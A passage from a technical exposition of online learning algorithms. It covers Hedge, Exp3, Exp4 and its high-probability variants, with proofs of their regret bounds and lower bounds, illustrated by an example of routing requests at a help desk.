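| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | A | 1 | 0 |

From the second round on, whichever policy is in the lead loses 1 in that round. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses at least 9,999, while A loses 4,999.5 and B loses 5,000, so the regret is about 5,000. De Rooij and colleagues show that the regret of following the leader is at most the number of times another policy overtakes the leader. That happens every round in this example, but only finitely often if losses are i.i.d. and one policy has the lowest expected loss, which is why following the leader does well in that case.

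The two totals never differ by more than 1/2, yet the learner moves all its probability to the other policy whenever the sign of the difference changes. A learner that shifted its probability in proportion to the evidence would stay close to fifty-fifty. Follow the perturbed leader, which descends from Hannan's 1957 strategy, does something similar by adding random noise to the totals before picking the policy with the lowest one. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, find it easier to analyse than weighted majority when the learner must adjust its settings during the game.

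### Hedge

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) extends weighted majority from right-or-wrong answers to any losses between 0 and 1. Freund and Schapire call the algorithm Hedge and introduce it with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and divides his stake in each race among friends, giving more to those who have been doing well.

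Write $\ell_t(\pi)$ for the loss of the action that policy π recommends in round t, and $S_t(\pi)$ for the sum of π's losses over the first t rounds. The learner picks a learning rate η > 0 and starts with every $S_0(\pi) = 0$. In round t it does the following:

1. It gives each policy the probability
$$P_t(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\eta S_{t-1}(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\eta S_{t-1}(\pi')}}.$$
2. It draws a policy from $P_t$ and takes the action that policy recommends.
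3. It observes the losses of all actions and adds $\ell_t(\pi)$ to the total of every policy, including those it did not draw.

A loss of 1 multiplies a policy's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, so when every loss is 0 or 1, Hedge is randomised weighted majority with $\beta = e^{-\eta}$. When $\eta$ is close to 0, the learner picks almost uniformly among policies, regardless of their past losses. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, Hedge becomes follow-the-leader.

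On the alternating losses above, with 10,000 rounds and the best η for two policies (about 0.024), Hedge gives the leader a probability of only 0.503. It loses about 5,029 in total on average, so its regret is about 30.

### The regret bound

The proof again tracks the total weight, now $W_t = \sum_\pi e^{-\eta S_t(\pi)}$, which starts at $W_0 = N$. Let $h_t = \sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\ell_t(\pi)$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$, and let $H_T = \sum_{t=1}^T h_t$.

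In one round, the total weight changes by the factor

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_\pi \frac{e^{-\eta S_{t-1}(\pi)}}{W_{t-1}}\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(\pi)} = \sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(\pi)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where X is the loss of a policy drawn from $P_t$. Hoeffding's lemma, which also lies behind the inequality in Section 2, says that for any random X between 0 and 1,

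$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta X} \le e^{-\eta\,\mathbb{E}X + \eta^2/8}.$$

To see why, let $f(\eta) = \ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta X}$, so that $f(0) = 0$ and $f'(0) = -\mathbb{E}X$. The second derivative $f''(\eta)$ is the variance of $X$ after reweighting each outcome by $e^{-\eta X}$, which is at most $1/4$ because $X$ lies between 0 and 1. Taylor's theorem then gives $f(\eta) \le -\eta\,\mathbb{E}X + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\cdot\frac14$.

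Since the average of X is $h_t$, each round multiplies the total weight by at most $e^{-\eta h_t + \eta^2/8}$. Multiplying over all rounds gives

$$W_T \le N e^{-\eta H_T + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

The total is also at least the weight of the best policy π* alone:

$$W_T \ge e^{-\eta S_T(\pi^*)}.$$

Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

$$H_T - S_T(\pi^*) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

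The left-hand side is the learner's regret, with its expected loss in each round in place of the loss it happened to draw. The first term on the right falls as η grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

When N and T are both large, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller leading term, as a later section shows.

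The term $\ln N/\eta$ arises because the learner starts without knowing which policy is best, and it is smaller for a learner that reacts more strongly to losses. The term $\eta T/8$ comes from reacting to differences that turn out to mean nothing, as the leader-follower does on alternating losses. Freund and Schapire's analysis replaces the exponential with a straight line instead of using Hoeffding's lemma, and its bound is about twice as large when the learner knows nothing about the losses in advance.

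### Three policies over four rounds

With η = ln 2, or about 0.69, each loss of 1 halves a policy's weight, which makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand. Suppose policies A, B and C have these losses:

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities | Losses | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
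| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

After round 1 the learner favours A, which turns out to be a mistake. By round 4 half the probability is on B, the best policy, with a total loss of 1. The learner's expected total loss is 2.07, so its regret is 1.07. The regret bound for this η is ln 3/0.69 + 0.69 × 4/8, or about 1.93.

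The total weight ends at 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.875. This lies between the proof's lower bound, B's weight of 0.5, and its upper bound, $3e^{-\eta H_T + \eta^2 T/8}$, which is 0.91 here.

### The help desk

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 requests, the best learning rate is $\sqrt{8 \times 6.91/10{,}000}$, or about 0.074, and the regret is at most about 186. If the best rule errs on 2,000 requests, the learner errs on at most 2,186 on average. The proof does not depend on the number of actions, so the same bound would apply to routing among ten teams if the desk could find out how every team would have done.

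At this learning rate, each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 7%. A rule that has made 10 more mistakes than another has a little under half the other's weight, and a rule that has made 100 more has about 1/1,700 of it.

Hedge's guarantee is useful even in short games. If the learner tunes η for about 350 requests, the regret bound is 0.1 per request. For i.i.d. losses with the same full feedback, Section 2 gave a regret bound of about 1,260 over 10,000 requests for following the policy with the lowest average loss. Hedge's bound over the same number of requests is much smaller, and it holds even when the losses follow no pattern.

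The exact choice of η is not critical. Using double or half the best value raises the bound by a quarter, to about 232, but using ten times the best value raises it to about 940.

### Why the price is ln N

The number of policies enters the proof only through the starting weight, so its effect is easiest to see in the best policy's probability. Rearranging the inequalities above shows that after T rounds this probability is at least

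$$\frac{1}{N}\, e^{\eta \times \text{regret} - \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Apart from a small correction in each round, every unit of regret multiplies the best policy's probability by $e^{\eta}$. That probability starts at $1/N$ and can't exceed 1, so it can grow by a factor of at most $N$, which limits regret to $(\ln N)/\eta$ before the corrections are counted. Similarly, the halving algorithm makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes because each one at least doubles the perfect rule's share of the list.

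Going from 1,000 rules to a million therefore only doubles ln N and raises the bound from 186 to about 263. The computation, however, grows in proportion to N, because the learner updates every policy's total in every round. With a million rules and 10,000 requests, that is ten billion updates.

Near-duplicate policies on the list add little to the regret bound. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if k policies all do well, the log N in their bound becomes log(N/k). The same replacement works for Hedge, because the final total weight then includes k good policies instead of one. If 100 of the 1,000 rules each make at most 2,000 mistakes, the learner's expected excess over 2,000 is at most about 124, even with η left at 0.074.

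The logarithm of the number of policies is no longer small when that number has to grow very quickly with the horizon. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) studies a broker who sets the terms of trade between a new seller and buyer in each round. The broker has a continuum of possible trading mechanisms and can run Hedge on a grid of them. A grid of spacing ε contains so many mechanisms that the logarithm of their number is about 1/ε. Hedge's regret against the best mechanism on the grid is then about $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$, while that mechanism can be worse than the best overall by about ε per round. A finer grid shrinks this gap but increases Hedge's regret, and the best choice of ε gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Di Gregorio and colleagues reduce this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ with a hierarchy of grids, using the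 fact that similar mechanisms earn similar profits, but their algorithm's running time is exponential in $\sqrt{T}$.

### Starting with unequal weights

Freund and Schapire let the learner start with any weights $w(\pi)$ that sum to 1, not just equal ones. In the proof, the total weight then starts at 1 and the best policy's weight ends at $w(\pi^*)e^{-\eta S_T(\pi^*)}$, so the $\ln N$ in the bound becomes $\ln(1/w(\pi^*))$. The bound holds against every policy at once, with that policy's starting weight in the logarithm.

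Suppose the help desk already uses one of the rules, and the manager gives it half of the starting weight and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. With η still at 0.074, the upper bound on regret falls from about 186 to about 102 against the current rule and rises to about 195 against any other rule. Lowering the first bound by 84 requests and raising the others by 9 looks like a good trade, even for someone only mildly confident in the current rule.

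Unequal starting weights also allow an infinite list of policies. Littlestone and Warmuth give the i-th policy the starting weight $1/(i(i+1))$, and these weights sum to 1. The penalty for competing with the thousandth policy is then ln(1,001,000), or about 13.8, roughly the same as with uniform weights over a million policies. Since no computer can store infinitely many weights, their algorithm starts with only the first few policies and adds more as its mistakes accumulate.

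The starting weights play the part of a Bayesian prior. De Rooij and colleagues point out that if a policy's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, and η = 1, Hedge's probabilities are exactly the ones that Bayes' rule gives. (Those losses can exceed 1, so the bound proved here doesn't cover them.)

### Choosing the learning rate when the horizon is unknown

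The best η depends on T, and a help desk may not know how many requests it will receive. One solution is the doubling trick, in which the learner divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and restarts Hedge at the beginning of each block with the η that suits the block's length. The total regret is at most the sum of the blocks' bounds. These grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ from one block to the next, so their sum is at most a constant multiple of the last one. Seldin bounds the total by $\sqrt2/(\sqrt2-1)$, or about 3.4, times the bound for a known horizon. For the help desk, this raises the bound from 186 to about 630. Most of the increase comes from the learner discarding what it has learned at each restart.

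Lowering η gradually avoids the restarts. Seldin uses $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ in round t, so the learning rate at the help desk is about 0.53 at the hundredth request and 0.053 at the ten-thousandth. The regret is then at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every T, or about 263 at the help desk. This bound is about 1.4 times the one for a known horizon.

AdaHedge, introduced by de Rooij and colleagues, sets the learning rate η from the observed losses. The proof above uses η/8 as a bound on the difference in each round between the learner's expected loss $h_t$ and the quantity $-\frac1\eta \ln \sum_\pi P_t(\pi)e^{-\eta\ell_t(\pi)}$. Often the difference is much smaller, for example when nearly all the probability is on policies that have the same loss. The learner can calculate it after each round, and AdaHedge sets η to ln N divided by the sum of these differences so far. The sum starts at zero,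 so η starts out infinite and the learner follows the leader. It becomes more cautious only as the differences add up. On easy losses η stays high, and a later section shows how much lower the regret can then be.

### What the proof assumes

Hoeffding's lemma requires each round's losses to lie in a known range. If they run from 0 to 100, the learner can divide them by 100 and use Hedge as before, but the regret bound becomes 100 times larger. For example, if the help desk counts a missed emergency as 100 ordinary mistakes, the bound rises from 186 to about 18,600, which is nearly useless if emergencies are rare.

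The proof gives a better bound, because the η²/8 term for a round becomes η²b²/8 when that round's losses span a range of b. If only 100 of the 10,000 requests are emergencies, the sum of the squared ranges is about a million, and the best η gives a bound of about 1,870. To choose this η, the learner needs to know roughly how many emergencies to expect. AdaHedge doesn't need the range in advance.

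If a single loss can be arbitrarily large, no learner can guarantee low regret. In the last round, an adversary could flip a coin to decide which of two policies loses a million and which loses nothing. Every learner would then lose half a million on average in that round.

The bound is on the expected loss $h_t$, so it holds even if the adversary knows the probabilities $P_t$, as long as it can't predict the draw in any round. If the adversary could predict the help desk's random number generator, the help desk would be no safer than a deterministic learner.

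Against an oblivious adversary, the learner could reuse one random number in every round without changing its expected loss, because under full feedback its probabilities don't depend on earlier draws. But its loss on a single run could then be far from the average, and an adaptive adversary could work out the number from the learner's past actions. With a fresh draw in each round, the random deviations mostly cancel. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows each round to depend on the past, the learner's actual loss exceeds $H_T$ by more than $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, this adds about 122 to the help desk's bound, so the regret on a single run is below about 308 with probability at least 95%.

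The learner needs no randomness if it can divide a decision among the policies. Freund and Schapire's gambler splits the stake and loses exactly $h_t$. Similarly, when a forecaster may answer with a number between 0 and 1, Littlestone and Warmuth's deterministic version predicts the weighted average. A request at the help desk is either urgent or not, so there the learner has to draw a policy at random.

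**Losses that the learner did not cause.** The proof doesn't need this premise, because it works for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, including one in which each loss depends on everything the learner has done. But when losses do depend on the learner's actions, $S_T(\pi^*)$ is no longer the loss the help desk would have had by using the best rule throughout (Section 1). If customers start to exaggerate because the learner often follows rules that look for alarming language, Hedge uses the exaggerated requests to score every rule, including one that ignores wording. The learner's regret against that rule can be below 186 even if the desk would have made far fewer mistakes by using it from the first day.

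## Exp4: exponential weights when only the chosen action's loss is seen

The help desk can't use Hedge to route requests among ten teams, because it only learns how the chosen team did. Exponential weights still works if the learner fills in the losses it doesn't see with importance-weighted estimates (Section 1), but the regret depends heavily on which policies share each estimate.

### Treating each rule as a slot machine

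*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced Exp3, the "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", which runs Hedge on importance-weighted loss estimates. Seldin proves that Exp3's expected regret over $T$ rounds with $n$ actions is at most $\sqrt{2Tn\ln n}$.

The help desk could run Exp3 on the ten teams. Its regret bound would be about 679, but only compared with sending every request to the same team. To compete with the 1,000 rules, the desk could treat each rule as a slot machine and set n = 1,000. The bound would then be about 11,750, which is more than the 10,000 requests the desk handles.

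Running a separate copy of Exp3 for each context doesn't work either. McMahan and Feldman (2012), in *Contextual Bandits*, ask whether a search engine that picks advertisements should treat "flower shop" and "rose shop" as different queries. If it does, what it learns from one query doesn't help with the other. At the help desk, almost every request has its own wording, so most copies would play only one round.

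McMahan and Feldman also show that Exp3 wastes information when it runs on policies. Suppose four policies have equal weights, and two recommend an advertisement for a petunia seller while the other two recommend one for a directory of florists. The learner follows policy 1, shows the petunia advertisement, and nobody clicks. Exp3 gives policy 1 an estimated loss of 1/0.25 = 4 and the others 0. But policy 2 recommended the same advertisement, so the learner knows its loss too. The probability of showing that advertisement was 0.5, so the learner can give policies 1 and 2 an estimate of 1/0.5 = 2 each. Both methods are right on average, but the second gives each policy a smaller estimate twice as often.

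### The algorithm

Exp4, also from Auer and colleagues, applies this idea in every round (the fourth "exp" stands for "expert"). The version below is Seldin's, which uses losses. Write $\hat S_t(\pi)$ for the total estimated loss of policy π over the first t rounds, starting from 0. In round t the learner does the following:

1. It gives each policy the probability $P_t(\pi) = e^{-\eta \hat S_{t-1}(\pi)} / \sum_{\pi'} e^{-\eta \hat S_{t-1}(\pi')}$, as in Hedge.
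2. It observes the context $x_t$ and collects every policy's recommendation $\pi(x_t)$.
3. It gives each action the total probability of the policies that recommend it:
$$p_t(a) = \sum_{\pi:\,\pi(x_t)=a} P_t(\pi).$$
4. It draws an action $a_t$ from $p_t$ and sees the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$.
5. It adds $\ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$ to the total of every policy that recommended $a_t$, and leaves the other totals unchanged.

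With 1,000 rules, ten teams and 10,000 requests, the best learning rate is about 0.012. If the chosen team had probability 0.5 and fails, its estimated loss is 2, and every rule that recommended it loses about 2% of its weight. If the team had probability 0.01 instead, its estimated loss is 100, and those rules lose about 69% of their weight.

The algorithm has no separate exploration step. Auer and colleagues worked with rewards, which raise the weight of whatever the learner picks, so they made the learner choose at random in a small share of rounds to avoid missing a good action. With losses, the weight of the policies that recommend the chosen action can only fall. While the learner isn't trying an action, that action's estimated loss doesn't change and the others' losses grow, so its probability rises.

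### Why K replaces N

The proof follows the one for Hedge. Let $W_t$ be the sum of $e^{-\eta \hat S_t(\pi)}$ over all policies, and write $\hat\ell_t(\pi)$ for the estimate that policy π receives in round t. As before,

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\, e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(\pi)}.$$

Hoeffding's lemma is no use here, because an estimate can be as large as $1/p_t(a_t)$. Instead, Seldin uses the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$. Together with $1 + y \le e^y$ it gives

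$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le \exp\Big(-\eta\sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\hat\ell_t(\pi) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\hat\ell_t(\pi)^2\Big).$$

The total weight starts at N and ends no lower than $e^{-\eta \hat S_T(\pi^*)}$, the weight of the best policy. Multiplying over all rounds, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

$$\sum_t\sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\hat\ell_t(\pi) - \hat S_T(\pi^*) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\sum_\pi P_t(\pi)\hat\ell_t(\pi)^2.$$

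Only the policies that recommended $a_t$ have a nonzero estimate, and together they have probability $p_t(a_t)$. So the inner sum on the left is $p_t(a_t) \times \ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$, which is the learner's actual loss. The estimates are right on average, so $\hat S_T(\pi^*)$ has expectation equal to the best policy's true total loss, and the left-hand side has expectation equal to the regret.

In the same way, the inner sum on the right is $\ell_t(a_t)^2/p_t(a_t)$, which is at most $1/p_t(a_t)$. This can be huge, but only when the learner takes an unlikely action, and it does that rarely. Its average is

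$$\sum_a p_t(a)\,\frac{1}{p_t(a)} \le K,$$

because the sum has one term for each action. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". If the learner updated only the policy it followed, the same calculation would have one term for each policy, and the result would be N. The step accounts for the whole difference between 1,175 and 11,750.

Putting the averages in, the regret is at most $\ln N/\eta + \eta KT/2$. The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln N/(KT)}$, and then

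$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2TK\ln N}.$$

For the help desk this is about 1,175. Hedge's bound was 186, smaller by a factor of $2\sqrt K$. The $\sqrt K$ comes from seeing only one loss in each round, and the 2 comes from using a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma.

Exp4 can guarantee a regret of 0.1 per request after about 13,800 requests, which is when the bound for Exp3 on rules first drops below the number of requests. The guarantee needs no i.i.d. assumption. In Section 2's example of a newly formed team, Exp4 leaves at most 2,675 requests unresolved on average, fewer than elimination left with full feedback. Over 100,000 requests, its regret is at most about 3,700.

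Against an adaptive adversary, the proof bounds only pseudo-regret, because it treats π* as fixed while averaging over the learner's draws. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) make this point about the original analysis in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*.

### Good on average, erratic on a single run

Exp4's regret on a single run can be much larger than the bound on its average regret. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2011) reports that it can be of order $T^{3/4}$. At 10,000 rounds $T^{3/4}$ is ten times $\sqrt T$, and at 100 million rounds it is a hundred times $\sqrt T$.

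The best policy's estimated total loss is right on average but can be far off on one run. Suppose that 999 rules send every request to team 2, which fails on 30% of them, and one rule sends every request to team 7, which fails on 10%. At first the learner picks team 7 with probability 0.001. If it picks team 7 on the first request and the team fails, the lone rule receives an estimated loss of 1,000, and its weight shrinks by a factor of more than 100,000. The rule regains its starting probability only after team 2 has failed about 1,000 times, which takes about 3,300 requests. During that time the learner leaves about 670 more requests unresolved than the lone rule would have. This is very unlikely, but the learner's estimates contain many smaller errors of the same kind.

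Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a learner can't reliably prevent this by using confidence bounds to keep the policies that could still be the best and picking uniformly among the actions they recommend, even when losses are i.i.d. Suppose one action always has loss 0 and another always has loss 1. In each round, one of the 1,000 policies, picked at random, recommends the bad action and the rest recommend the good one. Each policy has a total loss of only about 10 over 10,000 rounds, so the learner never has reason to discard any of them. But in every round some policy recommends the bad action, so the learner takes it about half the time and has a total loss of about 5,000.

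### Exp4.P

Beygelzimer and colleagues keep the exponential weights and change how the learner explores and scores. Their algorithm, Exp4.P, works with rewards, where the reward is 1 minus the loss. It gives every action a probability of at least

$$p_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{KT}},$$

which is 0.0083 at the help desk. This caps the estimates at about 120. In every round it also adds a bonus to the score of each policy, whether or not the learner took the recommended action. The bonus is

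$$\frac{1}{p_t(\pi(x_t))}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{KT}}.$$

For δ = 0.05, a policy gets a bonus of about 0.02 if it recommends a team that the learner chooses with probability 0.5. If the learner chooses that team with the minimum probability, the bonus is about 1.2, which is more than the reward for a resolved request. The learner then multiplies each policy's weight by the exponential of $p_{\min}/2$ times the sum of its estimated reward and bonus.

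The bonus makes up for bad luck. The sum of the terms $1/p_t(\pi(x_t))$ bounds the variance of a policy's estimated total, so the bonuses add up to something like a confidence width. Using an inequality of Freedman's type (Section 2), Beygelzimer and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy's true total reward is above its estimate plus this width. The best policy may still have had unlucky estimates, but its score with the bonus is high enough to compensate. They then show that the learner's own reward is close to the highest score on the list. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

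$$\text{regret} \le 6\sqrt{KT\ln(N/\delta)}.$$

The theorem assumes that $\ln(N/\delta) \le KT$ and that the list includes a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The help desk can meet the second condition by adding that policy as a 1,001st rule.

The bound is about 5,970 at the help desk, five times the bound for the weaker guarantee. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1 per request with 95% probability, the desk would need about 360,000 requests. PolicyElimination needed 23 million and assumed i.i.d. losses.

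*Explore no more* (2015) gets a smaller bound from a simpler change. Its algorithm, Exp4-IX, adds a small constant γ to the denominator of the importance-weighted estimate, so the learner divides the loss by $p_t(a_t) + \gamma$. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average, which favours policies whose actions the learner rarely takes, much as Exp4.P's bonus does. It also caps each estimate, at about 170 for the help desk, and the learner doesn't need to mix in random actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

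$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{2KT\ln N} + \Big(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln N}} + 1\Big)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

| Algorithm | Losses | Bound holds | Bound for 10,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyElimination | i.i.d. | with probability 95% | 39,000 |
| Exp3 on the rules | any | on average | 11,750 |
| Exp4 | any | on average | 1,175 |
| Exp4.P | any | with probability 95% | 5,970 |
| Exp4-IX | any | with probability 95% | 2,980 |

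### When there are more actions than policies

The proof of Exp4's bound uses K as an upper bound on the average of $1/p_t(a_t)$, which equals the number of different actions the policies recommend in a round. K is too large when no policy recommends some of the actions. If the 1,000 rules never recommend more than three teams for the same request, 3 can replace K, and the bound falls from 1,175 to about 644. Since N policies can't recommend more than N actions, min(N, K) can always replace K.

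McMahan and Streeter first obtained a bound of this kind in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. The original Exp4 spread its random exploration over all actions, including ones that no policy recommended. Their algorithm, NEXP, solves a small optimisation problem in each round to decide how much to explore each recommended action. In their example, 1,000 schemes choose among 10,000 advertisements over 100,000 rounds, and together they suggest at most 20 different advertisements for any query. The bound on regret per round is 0.097 for NEXP, 0.69 for Exp3 on the schemes and 2.18 for Exp4. The Exp4 bound is useless because no learner can lose more than 1 in a round. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) points out that plain Exp4 also achieves a bound of this form, and that the number of recommended actions can vary from round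 to round.

McMahan and Streeter also discuss an earlier experiment in which Exp4 chose among three active-learning programs, each of which picked the next unlabelled example for a person to label. The pools held 215 to 8,300 examples, so there were far more actions than policies. Exp4 did about as well as the best program, and on some problems better than all three. McMahan and Streeter suggest that its random exploration may have helped by giving the programs labelled examples they would not have picked.

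The regret bound doesn't explain this success, because each program's advice depended on the examples Exp4 had already chosen, and regret only counts the advice given during that run (Section 1).

### When there are few policies per action

Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, improved the order of Exp4's regret bound from $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ to $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. His algorithm keeps Exp4's loss estimates, but its weights fall off as a power of the estimated loss instead of exponentially. Policies with high estimated losses therefore keep more probability, and their loss estimates are less noisy. Chase and colleagues proved in 2025 that no algorithm can improve on this order.

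The improvement is small when there are many policies for each action. At the help desk, ln N is 6.9 and ln(N/K) is 4.6, which would lower the bound by 18% if the constants were the same, but the improved bound has larger ones. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof with explicit constants. The sharpest line of that proof gives a regret bound of about 1,760 for the help desk, compared with Exp4's 1,175. If there are as many actions as policies, the same line gives $\sqrt{8NT}$, which has no logarithm and is smaller than Exp4's $\sqrt{2NT\ln N}$ once N is at least 55.

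### When the policies mostly agree

Suppose the 1,000 rules agree on 9,500 of the 10,000 requests and split among the ten teams on the other 500. When all the rules agree, Exp4 follows their common recommendation and has the same loss as every rule. It then adds the same estimate to every total, so the probabilities don't change. Any regret comes from the other 500 requests. If the learner sets η for a game of 500 rounds, the regret bound is about 263 instead of 1,175.

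To choose that η, the learner needs to know roughly how often the rules will disagree. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues remove this requirement by having the learner start with a low guess for the amount of disagreement. Whenever the disagreement so far exceeds the guess, the learner at least doubles the guess and restarts. Their bound also includes the improved logarithm, but the constant in front is about 103. In this example the bound exceeds 20,000, so it is informative only for much longer games.

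Policies can also agree by choosing actions at random with nearly the same probabilities. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, study policies that are fixed distributions over actions, and write π(a) for the probability that π takes action a. They prove that Exp4's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{2T S^* \ln N}, \qquad S^* = \sum_a \Big(\max_\pi \pi(a) - \min_\pi \pi(a)\Big).$$

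The proof subtracts from every policy the probability that all policies share, since this common part affects all their losses equally.

For example, suppose ten policies each have a different favourite team. With probability 0.01 a policy sends a request to its favourite, and otherwise it picks a team at random. Then S* = 0.1, and the bound is about 68. Using McMahan and Streeter's measure, which is never below 1, gives about 224, and using K = 10, as in the original bound, gives 679. Any two of these policies differ by at most 0.01 in expected loss per request, or 100 over the whole game, so only the bound of 68 is informative.

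S* doesn't always reflect how similar the policies are. Suppose each of the ten policies avoids a different team and picks uniformly among the other nine. Any two policies are close, but for each team there is a policy that never uses it, so nothing can be subtracted. S* is then 1.11 and the bound is about 226. Eldowa and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities directly and then moves them to the nearest mixture of policies. Its bound in this case is about 145.

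### One weight per policy

Exp4 and all the variants above keep a weight for every policy, as Hedge does, and most need every policy's recommendation in every round. Getting these recommendations takes little computation if each policy is a keyword search, but it might take a lot if each is a large statistical model.

Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, reduce the work of updating the weights. Only the policies that recommended the chosen action receive a nonzero loss estimate, so the learner can leave the other weights unchanged. With a suitable data structure for drawing a policy, the expected time per round is proportional to the size of the largest group of policies that agree on an action. If the rules are evenly split among the ten teams, the learner updates 100 weights per request instead of 1,000. If nearly all the rules agree, the method saves almost no work. It assumes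 that the learner can look up which policies recommend a given action without evaluating each one.

Kale's paper is mainly about a learner that consults only M of the N policies in each round. In its simpler form, his bound is

$$\sqrt{2T\min(K,M)\,\frac{N}{M}\ln N}.$$

If the help desk consulted only 100 of its 1,000 rules for each request, the regret bound would roughly triple, from 1,175 to about 3,720.

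Neither method reduces the number of weights the learner has to store, and storing them all is impossible if the list contains, say, every decision tree of a certain size. Beygelzimer and colleagues expect that Exp4.P can sometimes avoid storing every weight when the list has a regular structure, for instance if it consists of all prunings of a single decision tree. Other large classes need the oracle-based algorithms of a later section.

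## The smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee

At the help desk, Hedge's regret is at most 186 with full feedback (Section 3) and Exp4's is at most 1,175 with bandit feedback (Section 4). A lower bound limits how much a better algorithm could improve on these guarantees. Every algorithm has expected regret at least as large as the lower bound on some sequence of losses, though the sequence may differ from one algorithm to the next.

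To prove this, we can use one random way of generating losses for all algorithms instead of finding a separate bad sequence for each. It is enough that every algorithm has an average regret of, say, 160 on these losses. An average can't exceed all of the numbers that go into it, so for each algorithm at least one table of losses gives a regret of 160 or more. An oblivious adversary that knows the learner's program can pick that table before play begins.

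### Fair coins

Suppose the help desk sorts requests into urgent and not urgent, with full feedback. Each of the 1,000 rules answers every request by flipping its own fair coin, and another fair coin decides the right answer. As in Section 1's example with ten constant policies, every learner and every rule makes 5,000 mistakes on average over 10,000 requests. But each rule's number of mistakes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt T/2 = 50$, so the luckiest of the 1,000 rules makes noticeably fewer than 5,000.

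In a long game the totals are close to normally distributed. The chance that a normal variable falls more than z standard deviations below its mean is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, so about $Ne^{-z^2/2}$ of the N policies do that well. This number drops to 1 at $z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$. The luckiest policy therefore ends up about

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\sqrt{2\ln N} = \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

below T/2, and this gap is the learner's regret. The argument goes back to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, and the expression is exactly Hedge's upper bound. Seldin calls such a close match between upper and lower bounds extremely rare.

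The two bounds agree only in the limit, because the rough formula for the normal distribution overstates the luck of the best policy. *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2019) gives an integral for the average maximum of N normal variables and evaluates it numerically. For N = 1,000 the result is 3.24 standard deviations rather than the rough formula's 3.72, so fair coins force a regret of about 162 at the help desk. No algorithm can guarantee less, and Hedge guarantees 186. With a million rules, the lower bound is 243 and Hedge guarantees 263.

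For a particular N and T, this direct calculation is more useful than a general formula. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) gives a lower bound that holds for every finite N and T and has the right constant in the limit. But for the help desk that bound is negative, and it becomes positive only with more than about 27,000 policies.

A regret guarantee for a single run must also allow for bad luck. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) shows that fair coins give every algorithm regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ with probability at least 1/4, and that any bound that holds with probability 1 − δ must be at least of order $\sqrt{T\ln(N/\delta)}$. So the extra 122 requests that Section 3 added for 95% confidence could shrink by at most a constant factor.

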